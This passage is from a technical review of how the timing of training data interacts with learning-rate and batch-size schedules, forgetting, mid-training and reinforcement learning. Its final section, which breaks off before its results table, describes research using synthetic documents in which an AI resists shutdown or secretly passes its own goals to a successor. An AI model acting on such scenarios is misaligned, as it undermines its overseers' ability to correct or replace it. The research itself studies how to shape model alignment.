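Here A is the loss from the shared features, which does not depend on where the mathematics goes.

At a constant learning rate, R₀ and the bias are the same for every placement. The variance is lowest when R_s is as large as possible at every step, which means that as much of the mathematics data as possible remains to be seen. A final phase of only mathematics data achieves this.

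When the learning rate falls, R₀, the total in the first table above, depends on where the mathematics is placed. For a feature where λ times the peak learning rate is 0.002, a total of 69 leaves 76% of the initial loss, 265 leaves 35%, and 804 leaves 4%. Moving mathematics earlier therefore reduces the bias and suppresses the noise from before that point more strongly, but it leaves less mathematics to suppress the noise that comes afterwards.

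The researchers proved that, when the learning rate decays linearly, ending with only mathematics data is not the best choice if the rate is already below about 63% of its peak when that phase begins. In the 10% experiment with the long decay, the rate had dropped to 12% of its peak by then.

They could also derive the best schedule for a linear decay that starts with the phase, under extra assumptions about how curvature and noise vary across features and for a sufficiently long run. It has three stages. The model first trains only on web text, then on a mixture with a growing share of mathematics, and finally on mathematics alone. During the middle stage, the share of mathematics depends on the current learning rate:

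$$\gamma_t = C\left(\frac{1}{\eta_t}\right)^{p}, \qquad p = \frac{2(b-1)}{b+1}$$

Here C is a constant, and b is a number between 1 and 3 that depends on the assumed distribution of curvature and noise. If b is 2, the share of mathematics grows by a factor of about 1.6 each time the learning rate halves. The experiments on language models covered only a sudden jump and a straight ramp, so only the theory and its simulations support the three-stage schedule.

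The quadratic model leaves out ordinary forgetting. In it, web text never pulls a mathematical feature back towards an older value, and only noise disturbs the feature. In a real language model, training on web text can also overwrite what the model learned from mathematical data, which would strengthen the case for placing that data late. The quadratic model also assumes plain gradient descent, while the experiments used AdamW.

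### When should the decay begin?

If the mathematics needs a high learning rate and the finished model needs little noise, it makes sense to introduce the mathematics first and lower the rate afterwards. The researchers tested this in 19 series of runs, each of which kept the data schedule fixed and varied only when the decay began. In every series, loss was lowest when the decay covered the last 10–40% of the period with mathematics. A constant rate and a decay that began with the first mathematics both gave higher losses.

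When the 630-million-parameter model switched suddenly to pure mathematics, the best decay covered the last 40% of that period. It lowered the loss from 1.5394 to 1.5156 with the smallest budget and from 1.3826 to 1.3690 with the largest. When the share of mathematics rose gradually from zero, the best decay covered the last 20%, but the period was twice as long, so the decay took about the same number of steps.

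A 3-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model did best with an even shorter decay, 20% after a jump and 10% with a ramp. For this model, lowering the learning rate as soon as the mathematics was introduced was often worse than not lowering it at all. In one setting, the loss was 1.649 with immediate decay, 1.618 with no decay and 1.608 with delayed decay. The mathematics in that setting lasted only 238 steps, so immediate decay left little time for large updates. The best percentages stayed the same when Python code replaced the mathematics.

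The quadratic model gives another reason for the delay. Noise builds up in the mathematical features during the long web phase, which has no mathematical data to correct it. Large updates at the start of the mathematical phase remove this noise as well as the original error.

Wang and colleagues had found that when the data doesn't change, the best decay lasts nearly the same number of steps in runs of any length. Here the best percentage stayed constant, so the decay grew from 400 steps with the smallest budget to 1,910 with the largest. The researchers tried only a few percentages, but the difference is too large for that alone to explain. A decay on new data also has to be long enough for the model to learn from that data, and a larger dataset contains more to learn.

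Boss Zhipin and JetBrains already work this way. In OLMo 2, the final decay instead began when the new data was introduced, with the learning rate already reduced. The model might have learned more if the rate had been higher at the start of that phase, but nobody has tested this at OLMo 2's scale.

### Changing the batch size instead

The learning rate is not the only way to control noise. A larger batch also makes each step less noisy, but the same number of tokens then gives fewer steps. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should LLMs Consume High-Quality Data?*, used this to study placement at a constant learning rate. They worked with a regression model in which high-quality and low-quality data teach the same thing, but the low-quality data have noisier labels. For a run of length t, measured as the number of steps times the learning rate, the avoidable part of the loss is proportional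 to

$$t^{-s} + \eta\int_0^t K(t-\tau)\,\frac{\sigma^2(\tau)}{b(\tau)}\,d\tau, \qquad K(u) = (u+1)^{-(2-1/\beta)}$$

The first term is the signal the model has yet to learn, and it falls as the model takes more steps. The second is the accumulated noise. Each batch adds noise proportional to σ²/b, where σ² is the label noise of its data and b is the batch size, and this contribution fades as training continues. In *Optimal Learning-Rate Schedules under Functional Scaling Laws*, Li, Wang and colleagues describe the exponent s, which is small for hard tasks, as the rate at which the model learns the signal, and β as governing how fast it forgets noise.

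If the batch size is constant, the best data belong at the end, because recent noise has faded least. If the developer can change the batch size too, the answer depends on the task:

- On easier tasks, where s is greater than 1 − 1/β, noise is the bottleneck. The batch size should shrink in proportion to the noise in the data, so text with a quarter of the noise gets a quarter of the batch size. The model then takes four times as many steps on that text with no more noise per unit of training. With this adjustment, any position for the good data is equally good.
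- On harder tasks, where s is below that threshold, learning the signal is the bottleneck. The batch should stay as small as the hardware allows for most of the run. The good data come last, and the batch grows only near the end.

Zhu and colleagues turned this into a mid-training recipe called Drop-Stable-Rampup, which lowers the batch size when the better data are introduced, keeps it low for a while, and then raises it. They first tested the drop on a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion parameters, 2.4 billion of them active for each token. The table gives average scores on 14 benchmarks.

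| Batch size | Training continues on pretraining data | Training continues on mid-training data |
|---|---|---|
| Constant 4k | 32.60 | 46.68 |
| Rising from 4k to 8k | 33.79 | 47.71 |
| Dropping to 1k, then rising to 8k | 33.24 | 49.07 |
| Constant 2k | – | 46.94 |

The drop helped only when better data came with it, as the theory predicts. Taking more steps cannot fully explain the benefit, because the run with a constant batch of 2k took the most steps and did worse than both rising schedules.

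In the main comparison, Zhu and colleagues mid-trained the same architecture on 108 billion tokens with each schedule. Drop-Stable-Rampup averaged 51.46, compared with 49.76 for WSD and 48.48 for cosine decay. It scored 69.8 on GSM8K and 39.7 on MATH, compared with 65.6 and 36.9 for WSD. They chose the length of the low-batch phase by validation loss on MMLU and CMMLU, which both count toward the average, but every length they tried beat both baselines.

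In a repeat of the comparison with public data and untuned phases, the average rose from 15.2 for the best baseline to 18.5 in a 600-million-parameter model, and from 23.4 to 28.7 in the 15-billion-parameter one. The smaller batches used the hardware less efficiently, so training took 1.1 to 1.2 times as long.

These experiments test how to train on the late data. All the schedules introduced the data at the same point, so the results do not show that this point was the best one. They agree with the mathematics experiments that training on new data should start with strong updates and reduce noise afterwards. A smaller batch at the same learning rate means more steps over the same tokens, which increases the total learning rate per token, much as delaying the decay does.

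### Replay and small datasets

Mixing web text into the mathematical phase raised the loss on mathematics when the learning rate was constant or its decay was delayed. However, Kotha and Liang (2026) found in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* that replay can lower the loss on the target data. They trained 150-million-parameter models on 4 billion tokens in total. Only 4 million tokens came from the target domain, and they repeated these during training.

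Each gain is expressed as data efficiency, meaning how many times as much target data the baseline would need to reach the same loss. The baseline puts all the target data last, without replay. In the first column, pretraining and fine-tuning each have their own cosine schedule. In the other two, a single WSD schedule covers the whole run.

| Target data | Replay in fine-tuning | Replay in mid-training | Replay, with some target data moved earlier |
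|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 1.09× | 1.53× | 1.53× |
| Mathematics | 1.49× | 1.85× | 2.49× |
| Instructions | 1.87× | 2.06× | 4.80× |

The learning rate probably explains part of the mid-training results. The four million target tokens are 0.1% of the run, so unless the model reads them about a hundred times, they all fall within the last 10%, when the rate is already dropping. Replay stretches the final stage, so the target data start earlier and at a higher rate. The same was true in the mathematics experiments with a long decay, where mixing also helped. The rate had a large effect in Kotha and Liang's own baseline, where decaying it over the last 10% of the run instead of all of it raised data efficiency on mathematics by a factor of 28.

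That explanation does not work for fine-tuning, where the second stage has its own learning-rate schedule and replay does not move the target data to a higher rate. Kotha and Liang suggest two others: replay slightly reduces the instability of the first steps of fine-tuning, and a model trained only on a tiny dataset tends to fit its accidental details. This second problem did not arise in the mathematics experiments, because the model trained on each document at most once.

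Replay helped most when the model had not seen the target data before. In the code experiments, it stopped helping once three quarters of the target data was in the first stage. Replay also improved two 8-billion-parameter Llama models, by up to 4.5 percentage points on web navigation and 2 on questions in Basque.

Baek, Monti and colleagues (2026), in *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, go further and recommend introducing specialised data as early as possible. At the data company DatologyAI, they pretrained 1-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens and then fine-tuned them on 300 million tokens of music notation, chemistry or mathematical proofs. For some models, they also mixed the same specialised data into pretraining, at up to 5% of the tokens. At 5%, the data was repeated about 33 times.

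| Domain | Reduction in final loss | Saving in pretraining tokens for the same loss | Share of the gap to a 3B model closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 2.0% | 1.75× | 81% |
| Proofs | 1.5% | 1.56× | 133% |
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 1.40× | 23% |

Early exposure made later overfitting less severe. During pretraining, the surrounding web text kept the model from memorising the small dataset, even after dozens of passes. When the model was fine-tuned on the dataset alone, the loss on unseen examples began to rise after about five passes. Adding 10% or 20% replay to fine-tuning slowed the overfitting, but models without early exposure still did worse than those with it.

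This is limited evidence against late placement, because the experiment compares models that read the specialised data both early and at the end, during fine-tuning, with models that read it only during fine-tuning. The early passes were additional rather than moved from the end, so the experiment does not show that a developer with a fixed number of passes should use them early. More passes during fine-tuning would not have helped the other models, though, since Baek and colleagues stopped each run when its test loss stopped falling.

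### What the best placement depends on

Placement matters less when the dataset is large, because a large dataset fills so much of the phase that there is little choice about where to put it. In *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together*, the gap between the best and worst placements under the long decay shrank from 0.068 to 0.007 as the mathematics budget grew from 10% to 47.75%.

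A very small dataset has to be repeated, so the value of including it early depends on the length of the run. Baek and colleagues found that early exposure to music datasets of 3, 30 and 300 million tokens helped in a run of 40 billion tokens. From 120 billion tokens onwards, the benefit shrank for the two smaller sets and could become negative. In a 200-billion-token run, the 30-million-token set was better saved for the last 20 billion tokens. The best share also fell with run length, from 10% in runs under 30 billion tokens to 2–5% at 200 billion.

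Findings differ on which subjects benefit from an early start. Baek and colleagues found larger gains for data less like web text. In a separate translation experiment, the gain rose from about 2% to 5% as they removed Japanese from the general data. Kotha and Liang found the opposite pattern: code, the least web-like of their three domains, gained nothing from an early start, while instructions, the most web-like, gained the most. Kotha and Liang used much smaller datasets and a different measure, so the results do not directly contradict each other, but distance from web text does not reliably predict which subjects benefit.

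Model size has changed how large these effects are more than it has changed their direction. The result reversed between falling and constant learning rates in both models tested, and Baek and colleagues found that the benefit of early exposure grew as they went from 300 million to 3 billion parameters. The best length of decay differed between the 630-million-parameter model and the mixture-of-experts model, but these also differed in architecture, batch size and amount of pretraining, so the cause is unclear. All of these placement tests used models much smaller than frontier models.

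Whether saving the best data for the end helps can depend on what is measured, even for a single model. When the learning rate was constant, or began to decay when the mathematics data was introduced, schedules that lowered the loss on mathematics usually raised it on web text. A developer who cares about both might accept a final mixture with less mathematics than the one that gives the best mathematics score. Changing the mixture gradually also helps keep the load balanced across experts in mixture-of-experts models. A sudden switch to mathematics sent too many tokens to a few experts, and the imbalance took about 80 steps to subside. Raising the share of mathematics slowly largely avoided this, although it did not consistently improve the final loss.

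All the losses in the mathematics experiments also come from before post-training. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. The models pretrained without learning rate decay did better after fine-tuning, even though decay lowers the pretraining loss. The schedule that produces the best base model may therefore not produce the best assistant.

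## What carries over from one phase to the next?

Later training overwrites some of what a model has learned, but earlier phases still affect the finished model. Skills from mid-training usually survive fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and some raise test scores only after reinforcement learning. Models are most likely to lose abilities that the later data do not require, such as working with very long documents.

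### Forgetting

A model forgets when training on new data makes it worse at something it could do before. Researchers often measure this as the rise in loss on held-out pretraining text:

$$F = L_{\text{PT}}(\theta_{\text{FT}}) - L_{\text{PT}}(\theta_{\text{PT}})$$

Here θ_PT and θ_FT are the parameters before and after fine-tuning, and L_PT is the loss on pretraining text. This measure alone can mislead, because a model may forget little only because it barely changed during fine-tuning and so learned little. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore fine-tuned each model with many learning rates and compared forgetting at equal loss on the new data.

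How much a model forgets depends on how far its parameters move and how sharply the old loss rises along the way. At the end of pretraining the slope of the old loss is close to zero, so its curvature matters most:

$$F \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\Delta\|^2\,\kappa$$

Δ is the change in the parameters, ‖Δ‖ is its length, and κ is the curvature of the pretraining loss in that direction. Moving the parameters a distance of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.05 if the curvature is 10, but by only 0.01 if it is 2. In tests by Watts and colleagues, the formula usually overestimated forgetting, so it is more of a rough upper limit than a forecast.

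They reduced the curvature with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which looks for parameters whose loss stays low even after a small shift ε in the worst direction:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho} L_{\text{PT}}(\theta+\epsilon)$$

At each step, the program moves the parameters a short distance in the direction that increases the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original parameters. Computing two gradients instead of one roughly doubles the compute needed.

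Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) helped most in a 60-million-parameter model pretrained on 192 billion tokens and fine-tuned on code. At the same loss on code, the model's loss on pretraining text rose by about 0.5 after ordinary pretraining and by 0.1 after pretraining with SAM. The gap widened with more pretraining because the ordinary models became more fragile. Before fine-tuning, the SAM models were no better than the ordinary ones and often slightly worse.

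Watts and colleagues then used SAM only during the 50-billion-token mid-training of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2. Before fine-tuning, that model averaged 42.9 across a set of benchmarks, against 43.2 for the model trained with the standard recipe. When the models were fine-tuned on two mathematics datasets and one instruction dataset, the SAM model's average fell 22–35% less than the standard model's. SAM did not reduce forgetting when the fine-tuning data were from a fourth dataset, of music. How a model is trained in the last phase of pretraining can thus affect how much it retains from earlier phases after post-training, even when the data are the same.

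### Traces of the training order

Forgetting is one way the order of training could matter. To look for others, Elgaar and Amiri (*Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, 2026) trained models on the same 300 billion tokens in different orders. The text came from the Pile, a public collection of web pages, code, scientific papers and other sources. One order was random. The other three sorted passages by the age at which people learn the words in them, by how common those words are, or by how varied the verbs are. The models had 14 million to 410 million parameters. They also tested two of the orders on a 1-billion-parameter model.

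Elgaar and Amiri described each checkpoint by 14 statistics of its parameters, such as their overall size. They then fitted a hidden Markov model, which assigns each checkpoint to one of a few underlying states. With five states, training went through the same sequence of phases for every ordering of the data, although the time spent in each phase varied. These statistics describe the parameters only in aggregate, so two models in the same phase could still have learned different things.

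Sorting the training data by verb variety, from low to high, improved a small model's accuracy, and reversing the order lost much of the gain. But sorting by a property of the words also changed the mix of sources over the course of training. Sorting by word frequency, for example, put more GitHub code early and more web text late. The benefit may come as much from this changing mixture as from the words themselves.

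*Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) separates the effect of data order from the effect of data selection. For each of three sorting methods, it took the data that a model had read before its best checkpoint, shuffled it and trained a new model on it. The shuffled subset gave better results than the full data in random order, and the sorted subset did better still. Stopping each sorted run at its best point favours sorting somewhat, but the result agrees with Boss Zhipin's test, in which moving one copy of the good data to the end raised all six scores.

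A model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while reading, can encode when it learned something. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on six sets of questions about famous people, in sequence. They replaced every name with a random string so the model could not draw on what it knew from pretraining. Then they asked new questions about the same people and averaged the activations for each set. In a suitable projection, the six averages lay along a straight line in the order of training.

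A simple classifier could tell from the activations whether a person came from the first or the last set. It was right more than 90% of the time, even for people it had not been trained on. Fine-tuning for 30 more passes on all six sets mixed together, which did not require the model to keep the distinction, lowered the classifier's accuracy to about 63%, still well above the 50% expected by chance. When the sets were mixed from the start, accuracy was at chance.

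A set's position on the line mainly reflects how recently the model was trained on it. Training on an old set again moved its average to the recent end, though training longer on a set also moved it in that direction. The effect appeared in Qwen models with up to 3 billion parameters and in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. A model that can distinguish old information from new could treat them differently when they conflict, but Krasheninnikov and colleagues did not show that it does so by default. Their evidence also comes from short fine-tuning runs, where the sets differ from each other much more than stretches of pretraining usually do.

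### How mid-training prepares a model for fine-tuning

Mid-training helps fine-tuning most when its data resemble the fine-tuning data more than ordinary web text does. Liu and colleagues measure this as the "proximity advantage" of a mid-training mixture M for a fine-tuning dataset T:

$$PA(M \to T) = \text{prox}(M,T) - \text{prox}(\text{C4},T)$$

The models were pretrained on C4, a web corpus, and prox compares how often each token occurs in two datasets. The measure ignores word order, so it cannot distinguish a correct proof from the same words shuffled. It still predicted the benefits well, with a correlation of 0.87 for the smallest model.

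One study tested five kinds of mid-training data and fine-tuned the resulting models on four datasets. In the 1-billion-parameter model, mid-training with code lowered the loss after fine-tuning on Python from 2.174 to 1.888, while the other four mixtures changed it by at most 0.001. Mathematics data helped most on GSM8K, where code also helped slightly. On general instructions and science questions, no mixture made much difference.

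The next table shows how mid-training on matching data changes the loss at three model sizes, compared with pretraining on C4 alone. All losses are measured after fine-tuning, and negative numbers are improvements.

| Model size | Loss on code | C4 loss after code | Loss on mathematics | C4 loss after mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | −0.152 | −0.120 | −0.045 | +0.005 |
| 160M | −0.180 | −0.175 | −0.049 | −0.078 |
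| 1B | −0.286 | −0.005 | −0.091 | −0.116 |

The benefit for the target task grows with model size, but the effect on forgetting has no consistent trend. For code, it nearly disappears at 1 billion parameters, while for mathematics it is largest at that size.

Liu and colleagues also derived an upper limit on forgetting that suggests why mid-training might reduce it. For fine-tuning by gradient descent with a small learning rate η, it is

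$$F \le -\eta\sum_k \nabla L_{\text{PT}}(\theta_k)\cdot\nabla L_{\text{FT}}(\theta_k) + C\eta\,\bigl(L_{\text{FT}}(\theta_0)-L_{\text{FT}}^{*}\bigr)$$

L_FT is the loss on the fine-tuning data, L*_FT is its lowest possible value, θ₀ is the starting point, and C bounds the curvature of the pretraining loss. The sum is positive when the same steps improve both losses, which lowers the limit. The last term is small when the model already does well on the new task, and mid-training on similar data shrinks it by leaving less for fine-tuning to change.

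They also compared mid-training with continued pretraining, which switches completely to the specialised data. In models with 70 million and 160 million parameters, mid-training did better on both code and mathematics and led to less forgetting. After fine-tuning on code, for example, the larger model had a C4 loss of 5.079 with mid-training and 5.369 with continued pretraining. Continued pretraining was also worse than using no specialised data, which gave a loss of 5.254.

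The difference may come partly from when code was introduced, as well as from keeping web text in the mixture (replay). The mid-training run added 20% code after 12.6 billion tokens, while the continued pretraining run switched to pure code after 83 billion. Over the full 128 billion tokens, the continued pretraining run saw about twice as much code, but its learning rate was already low at the switch because both runs used a cosine schedule. If each code token is weighted by the learning rate at that point, the mid-training run's total is 1.4 to 2.4 times as large, depending on the final learning rate. The comparison therefore supports introducing code early and gradually rather than late and suddenly, but it doesn't separate the effects of timing and replay.

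### What larger models gain and lose

In *PRISM*, Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) mid-trained seven released base models with 3 to 24 billion parameters. They used about 27 billion tokens of web text, mathematics, code, science and chat, in sequences of about 8,000 tokens. The general test scores in the table are averages over six benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag and GSM8K.

| Model | Mathematics | Code | Science (GPQA-Diamond) | General tests |
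|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-4 Micro 3B | 26.3 → 43.0 | 1.3 → 8.6 | 21.6 → 34.3 | 66.0 → 62.9 |
| Granite-4-H Micro 3B | 13.3 → 46.6 | 0.7 → 11.8 | 20.9 → 32.7 | 64.5 → 64.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.6 → 41.3 | 0.1 → 9.8 | 26.9 → 24.1 | 60.9 → 60.0 |
| Granite-3.3 8B | 9.0 → 48.8 | 2.1 → 10.6 | 22.6 → 29.1 | 66.2 → 66.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2 → 36.4 | 0.0 → 5.8 | 20.2 → 21.0 | 62.8 → 65.2 |
| Nemotron-H 8B | 18.0 → 39.5 | 2.4 → 11.8 | 4.2 → 32.0 | 71.4 → 68.8 |
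| Mistral Small 24B | 9.5 → 47.0 | 0.2 → 10.1 | 22.6 → 22.1 | 75.0 → 69.5 |

Mathematics scores improve by 17 to 41 points, partly because the models answer differently. In the IBM Research study, Granite-3.3's average answer on MATH500 grew from 120 to 2,254 tokens, and its pass rate rose from 16.9% to 75.5%. Nemotron-H's answers also grew, from 452 to 1,928 tokens, but its pass rate fell from 66.6% to 61.6%. However, Runwal and colleagues report a rise from 49.5 to 76.6 for the same model in their main MATH500 evaluation.

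They describe general ability as preserved, but the averages don't show some of the losses. Granite-3.3's general score stays level only because GSM8K, one of the six tests, rises from 56.3 to 74.2. Without GSM8K, the average falls from 68.1 to 64.9. HellaSwag, TruthfulQA and WinoGrande each drop by more than five points. Mistral Small loses 5.5 points on the six tests together but holds steady on a second, harder set.

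In a test of different training lengths, most of this drop came early. Granite-4 Micro's general score fell from 66.0 to 63.5 within the first 10.5 billion tokens, then only to 63.2 by 31.5 billion. Its mathematics average had risen by 13.9 points at 10.5 billion tokens and by 16.1 at 31.5 billion. The drop seems to reflect a single adjustment to the new mixture rather than steady forgetting.

The largest loss was in handling long documents. On a test with inputs of 128,000 tokens, Granite-3.3 scored 59.1 before mid-training and 6.5 after, although it still did well with 8,000 tokens. Taking a weighted average of the original parameters (15%) and the mid-trained ones (85%), then training briefly on long text, brought the score back up to 42.2. A model can lose an ability almost completely within 27 billion tokens if the late data leave it out, even when most general test scores hardly change.

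### Reinforcement learning depends on earlier data

Reinforcement learning provides little training signal if the model never succeeds. When Runwal and colleagues applied it directly to four base models, without mid-training, the scores of three stayed near zero on the AIME mathematics competition. Granite-3.3 finished about 37 points lower in mathematics than it did when mid-training came first.

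The science scores are the clearest sign that the effects of mid-training carry over into reinforcement learning. The researchers mid-trained three models with and without science data, then gave both versions of each the same reinforcement learning. The table shows their scores on GPQA-Diamond, a test of expert-level science.

| Model | Science in mid-training | Before reinforcement learning | After training on mathematics and code | After training on mathematics, code and science |
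|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 19.5 | 23.1 | 24.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | 21.0 | 34.0 | 36.0 |
| Granite-3.3 8B | No | 19.0 | 35.5 | 35.7 |
| Granite-3.3 8B | Yes | 29.1 | 52.9 | 51.5 |
| Mistral 7B | No | 16.0 | 29.1 | 28.3 |
| Mistral 7B | Yes | 24.1 | 40.9 | 41.8 |

For Llama, the science data made a difference of only 1.5 points straight after mid-training, but 11 points after reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. Testing only at that earlier point would have missed most of the effect. Practice with the question format is unlikely to explain the gap, because adding science questions to reinforcement learning did not close it.

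Reinforcement learning also changed the parameters much less than mid-training did. In Granite-3.3, mid-training changed about 91% of them by more than 1%, while reinforcement learning changed only about 4% by that much. Reinforcement learning's changes were similar in size whether or not mid-training had come first, yet the results were very different. Small parameter changes can have large effects on behaviour, so these figures alone do not prove that mid-training contributed more than reinforcement learning.

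The mid-trained models had also trained on 27 billion more relevant tokens than those that went straight to reinforcement learning. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) removed this advantage by giving every combination of mid-training and reinforcement learning the same total computation. They pretrained 100-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens of generated arithmetic word problems needing 2 to 10 operations. Mid-training and reinforcement learning then used problems with 11 to 14 operations. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, combining the two stages beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8%.

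The best split of computation between mid-training and reinforcement learning depended on the goal. For problems as hard as those in mid-training, using a fifth of the computation for reinforcement learning gave the best accuracy on a single attempt. For harder problems, it was better to use most of it for reinforcement learning.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied the share of pretraining problems whose stories took place in a second setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. These problems needed only two operations. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train the model on problems of all lengths in both settings. When the second setting made up 0% or 0.1% of pretraining, the model did not learn to solve problems in it. At 1%, the model could solve even problems with 20 operations. A small amount of early data can therefore make a large difference if later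 training builds on it. The 1% threshold may not apply to ordinary text, where a missing subject overlaps with many others.

*ReMiT* uses the connection in the opposite direction, with a model that has already been through reinforcement learning guiding the mid-training of the next one. For each token, the method calculates how much more probable the finished model finds it than the model in training does:

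$$d_t = \log p_{\text{RL}}(x_t\mid x_{<t}) - \log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

It subtracts the average gap d̄ for the sequence and turns the result into a weight for that token's loss:

$$w_t = \text{clip}\bigl(2\sigma(d_t-\bar d\,),\;1-\epsilon,\;1+\epsilon\bigr)$$

The logistic function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and a token with an average gap has a weight of 1. The limits 1 − ε and 1 + ε keep any token from counting too much or too little. Tokens with large gaps are often words that organise an argument, such as "Therefore". The method improved results on ten benchmarks by 3% on average, and an improvement of more than 2% remained after post-training.

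*ReMiT* also reports that the finished model's token probabilities are much closer to those of the mid-trained model than to those of the model before mid-training. This is partly expected because reinforcement learning started from the mid-trained model and usually changes the parameters little.

### A better base model can be a worse starting point

Learning-rate decay improves a model late in pretraining, but Yano and colleagues found that this benefit disappears after fine-tuning. The table shows the average score of the constant-rate model minus that of the best model with any decay, before and after fine-tuning on the same instruction data. The best model with decay was chosen separately at each stage.

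| Model and training | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| 8B | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| 1B with mid-training | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| 8B with mid-training | −2.1 | +1.1 |
| 1B on 2T tokens | −1.5 | +0.7 |
| 1B on 2T tokens, then 500B of mid-training | −0.3 | +1.4 |

The sign reverses in all six cases. The gains after fine-tuning are small, and a gain of 0.3 points could easily be chance, but the same reversal in every case is harder to dismiss. Yano and colleagues tuned the fine-tuning learning rate separately for each model, so a poor choice of rate for the decayed models is unlikely to explain the pattern.

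The curvature of the loss may explain this. At 1 billion parameters, decay left the model at a point where the loss curved two to three times as sharply, and models with sharper curvature tended to score lower after fine-tuning (correlation −0.71 over seven schedules). Watts and colleagues found something similar at 60 million parameters, where decaying over 20% of the run gave the lowest pretraining loss, but decaying over 5% gave the best trade-off between learning and forgetting.

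The mid-training data were the same under every schedule, so these results are not evidence against the data. They suggest that fine-tuning, which moves the parameters again, can undo some of the noise reduction from a slow decay while leaving the skills learned from the data largely intact. Yano and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning, so the advantage of a constant learning rate may not extend to reinforcement learning.

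### Does early training matter less in larger models?

Larger models may have enough spare capacity to recover from a poor start. Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, first tested this with small image classifiers. They trained some on randomly labelled images and then on correct labels, and others on correct labels from the start. The second stage was four times as long as the first and continued until accuracy stopped improving. Narrow networks that began with random labels remained less accurate than those that began with correct ones, but in wide networks the gap almost disappeared. The narrow networks had mostly forgotten the random labels by then, so early training can have a lasting effect even after a network forgets most of what it learned.

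Their language-model results are harder to interpret. Models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters spent the first half of training on either English or another kind of text, such as code or German. The second half was 75% English for all of them. Those that started with other text ended with a higher loss on English at every size. But English made up only 37.5% of their total training, compared with 87.5% for the others, so much of the difference may come from how much English they were trained on rather than when.

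Harwani and Zheng reduced the gap by replacing 30% of all training steps with English text from the later phase. This also raised the share of English to about 56%, so their experiment does not separate the effect of order from the effect of amount either. Even the longest runs used only about 1.4 billion bytes of text, far less than normal pretraining.

Elgaar and Amiri also found weaker effects in larger models. Random order produced noisier gradients than sorted text in models with up to 70 million parameters, but by 410 million the differences had narrowed. By contrast, the benefits of sharpness-aware pretraining were larger at 60 million and 150 million parameters than at 20 million when the number of tokens per parameter was fixed.

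The evidence that early learning lasts is strongest for skills that later training keeps using, such as scientific reasoning and writing out the steps of a solution. Runwal and colleagues saw these skills carry over into reinforcement learning in models of up to 24 billion parameters. The experiments on data order, proximity and very small early exposures used models with 1 billion parameters or fewer. These experiments show that a model's training history can affect it later, but they don't reliably show how large the effect is in a frontier model.

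## Can late training data change a model's values?

Training a model on documents about how AI systems behave can change the choices it makes in tests, and the effect on the base model is largest when the documents come last in training. But a small amount of fine-tuning toward the opposite behavior can reverse the change, and the evidence is mixed on whether it carries over to realistic tasks.

"Values" here means the choices a model makes and the attitudes it states across a range of test situations. The word implies nothing about inner goals. Whether a shift in these choices and attitudes amounts to a changed training objective is a separate question.

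### How a description can become a behaviour

A base model has only learned to predict text, so a document in which an AI refuses to deceive people changes what the model predicts about AI systems but doesn't act as an instruction. If a prompt begins "You are an AI assistant" and then offers two actions, the model continues it the way similar texts in its training data usually continued.

Suppose the training data contain many passages in which an AI could resist being shut down, and it resists in a share q of them. If the model gives resistance a probability p, its average loss at that point in the text is

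$$-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p)$$

The expected loss is lowest when the model's predicted probability matches the frequency in the training data (p = q). If the AI resists shutdown in 50 of 100 passages, the best predicted probability of resistance is 50%. Adding 400 passages in which the AI accepts shutdown lowers it to 10%, even though nobody has rewarded the model for accepting shutdown.

Real models generalise from similar situations rather than keeping a separate count for each one. They can also apply a statement from one document in a quite different context, which researchers call out-of-context learning. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) uses the term "alignment prior" for the mix of aligned and misaligned behaviour that a base model draws on when a prompt gives it a role, and post-training starts from that mix.

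The effect seems to be stronger when the documents are explicitly about AI. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on two sets of 5,400 documents that favoured animal welfare. One set also claimed that helpful and harmless AI systems naturally develop empathy for non-human beings. The model trained on that set scored higher on a test of concern for animals.

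### Early, late or throughout

Tice and colleagues tested when such documents have the most effect. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then mid-trained them on another 50 billion tokens while the learning rate rose again and then fell to zero. They used other language models to write about 11 billion tokens of synthetic documents, including news articles, research papers and science fiction. In each document, an AI faces a high-stakes situation and takes either the aligned or the misaligned action, and the text explains why the AI avoided the alternative.

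The test has 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. In one of them, an AI is designing its successor and can either pass on its developers' goals or secretly pass on its own. Of the questions, 2,671 come from articles and podcasts about AI safety, and the synthetic documents cover the situations in them. The other 1,503 come from a textbook and have no matching documents.

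For some models, the documents made up about 1% of all tokens throughout training. For others, they appeared only in mid-training, the last 9% of base training, also at 1% of tokens. The team trained a third variant on 1 billion more tokens after mid-training, half from the documents and half replayed from earlier training data. Tice and colleagues call this the final 1% of training, although it is closer to 0.2% of the tokens. All models then went through the same post-training, which consisted of supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations and a stage that teaches the model to favour the better of two answers. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

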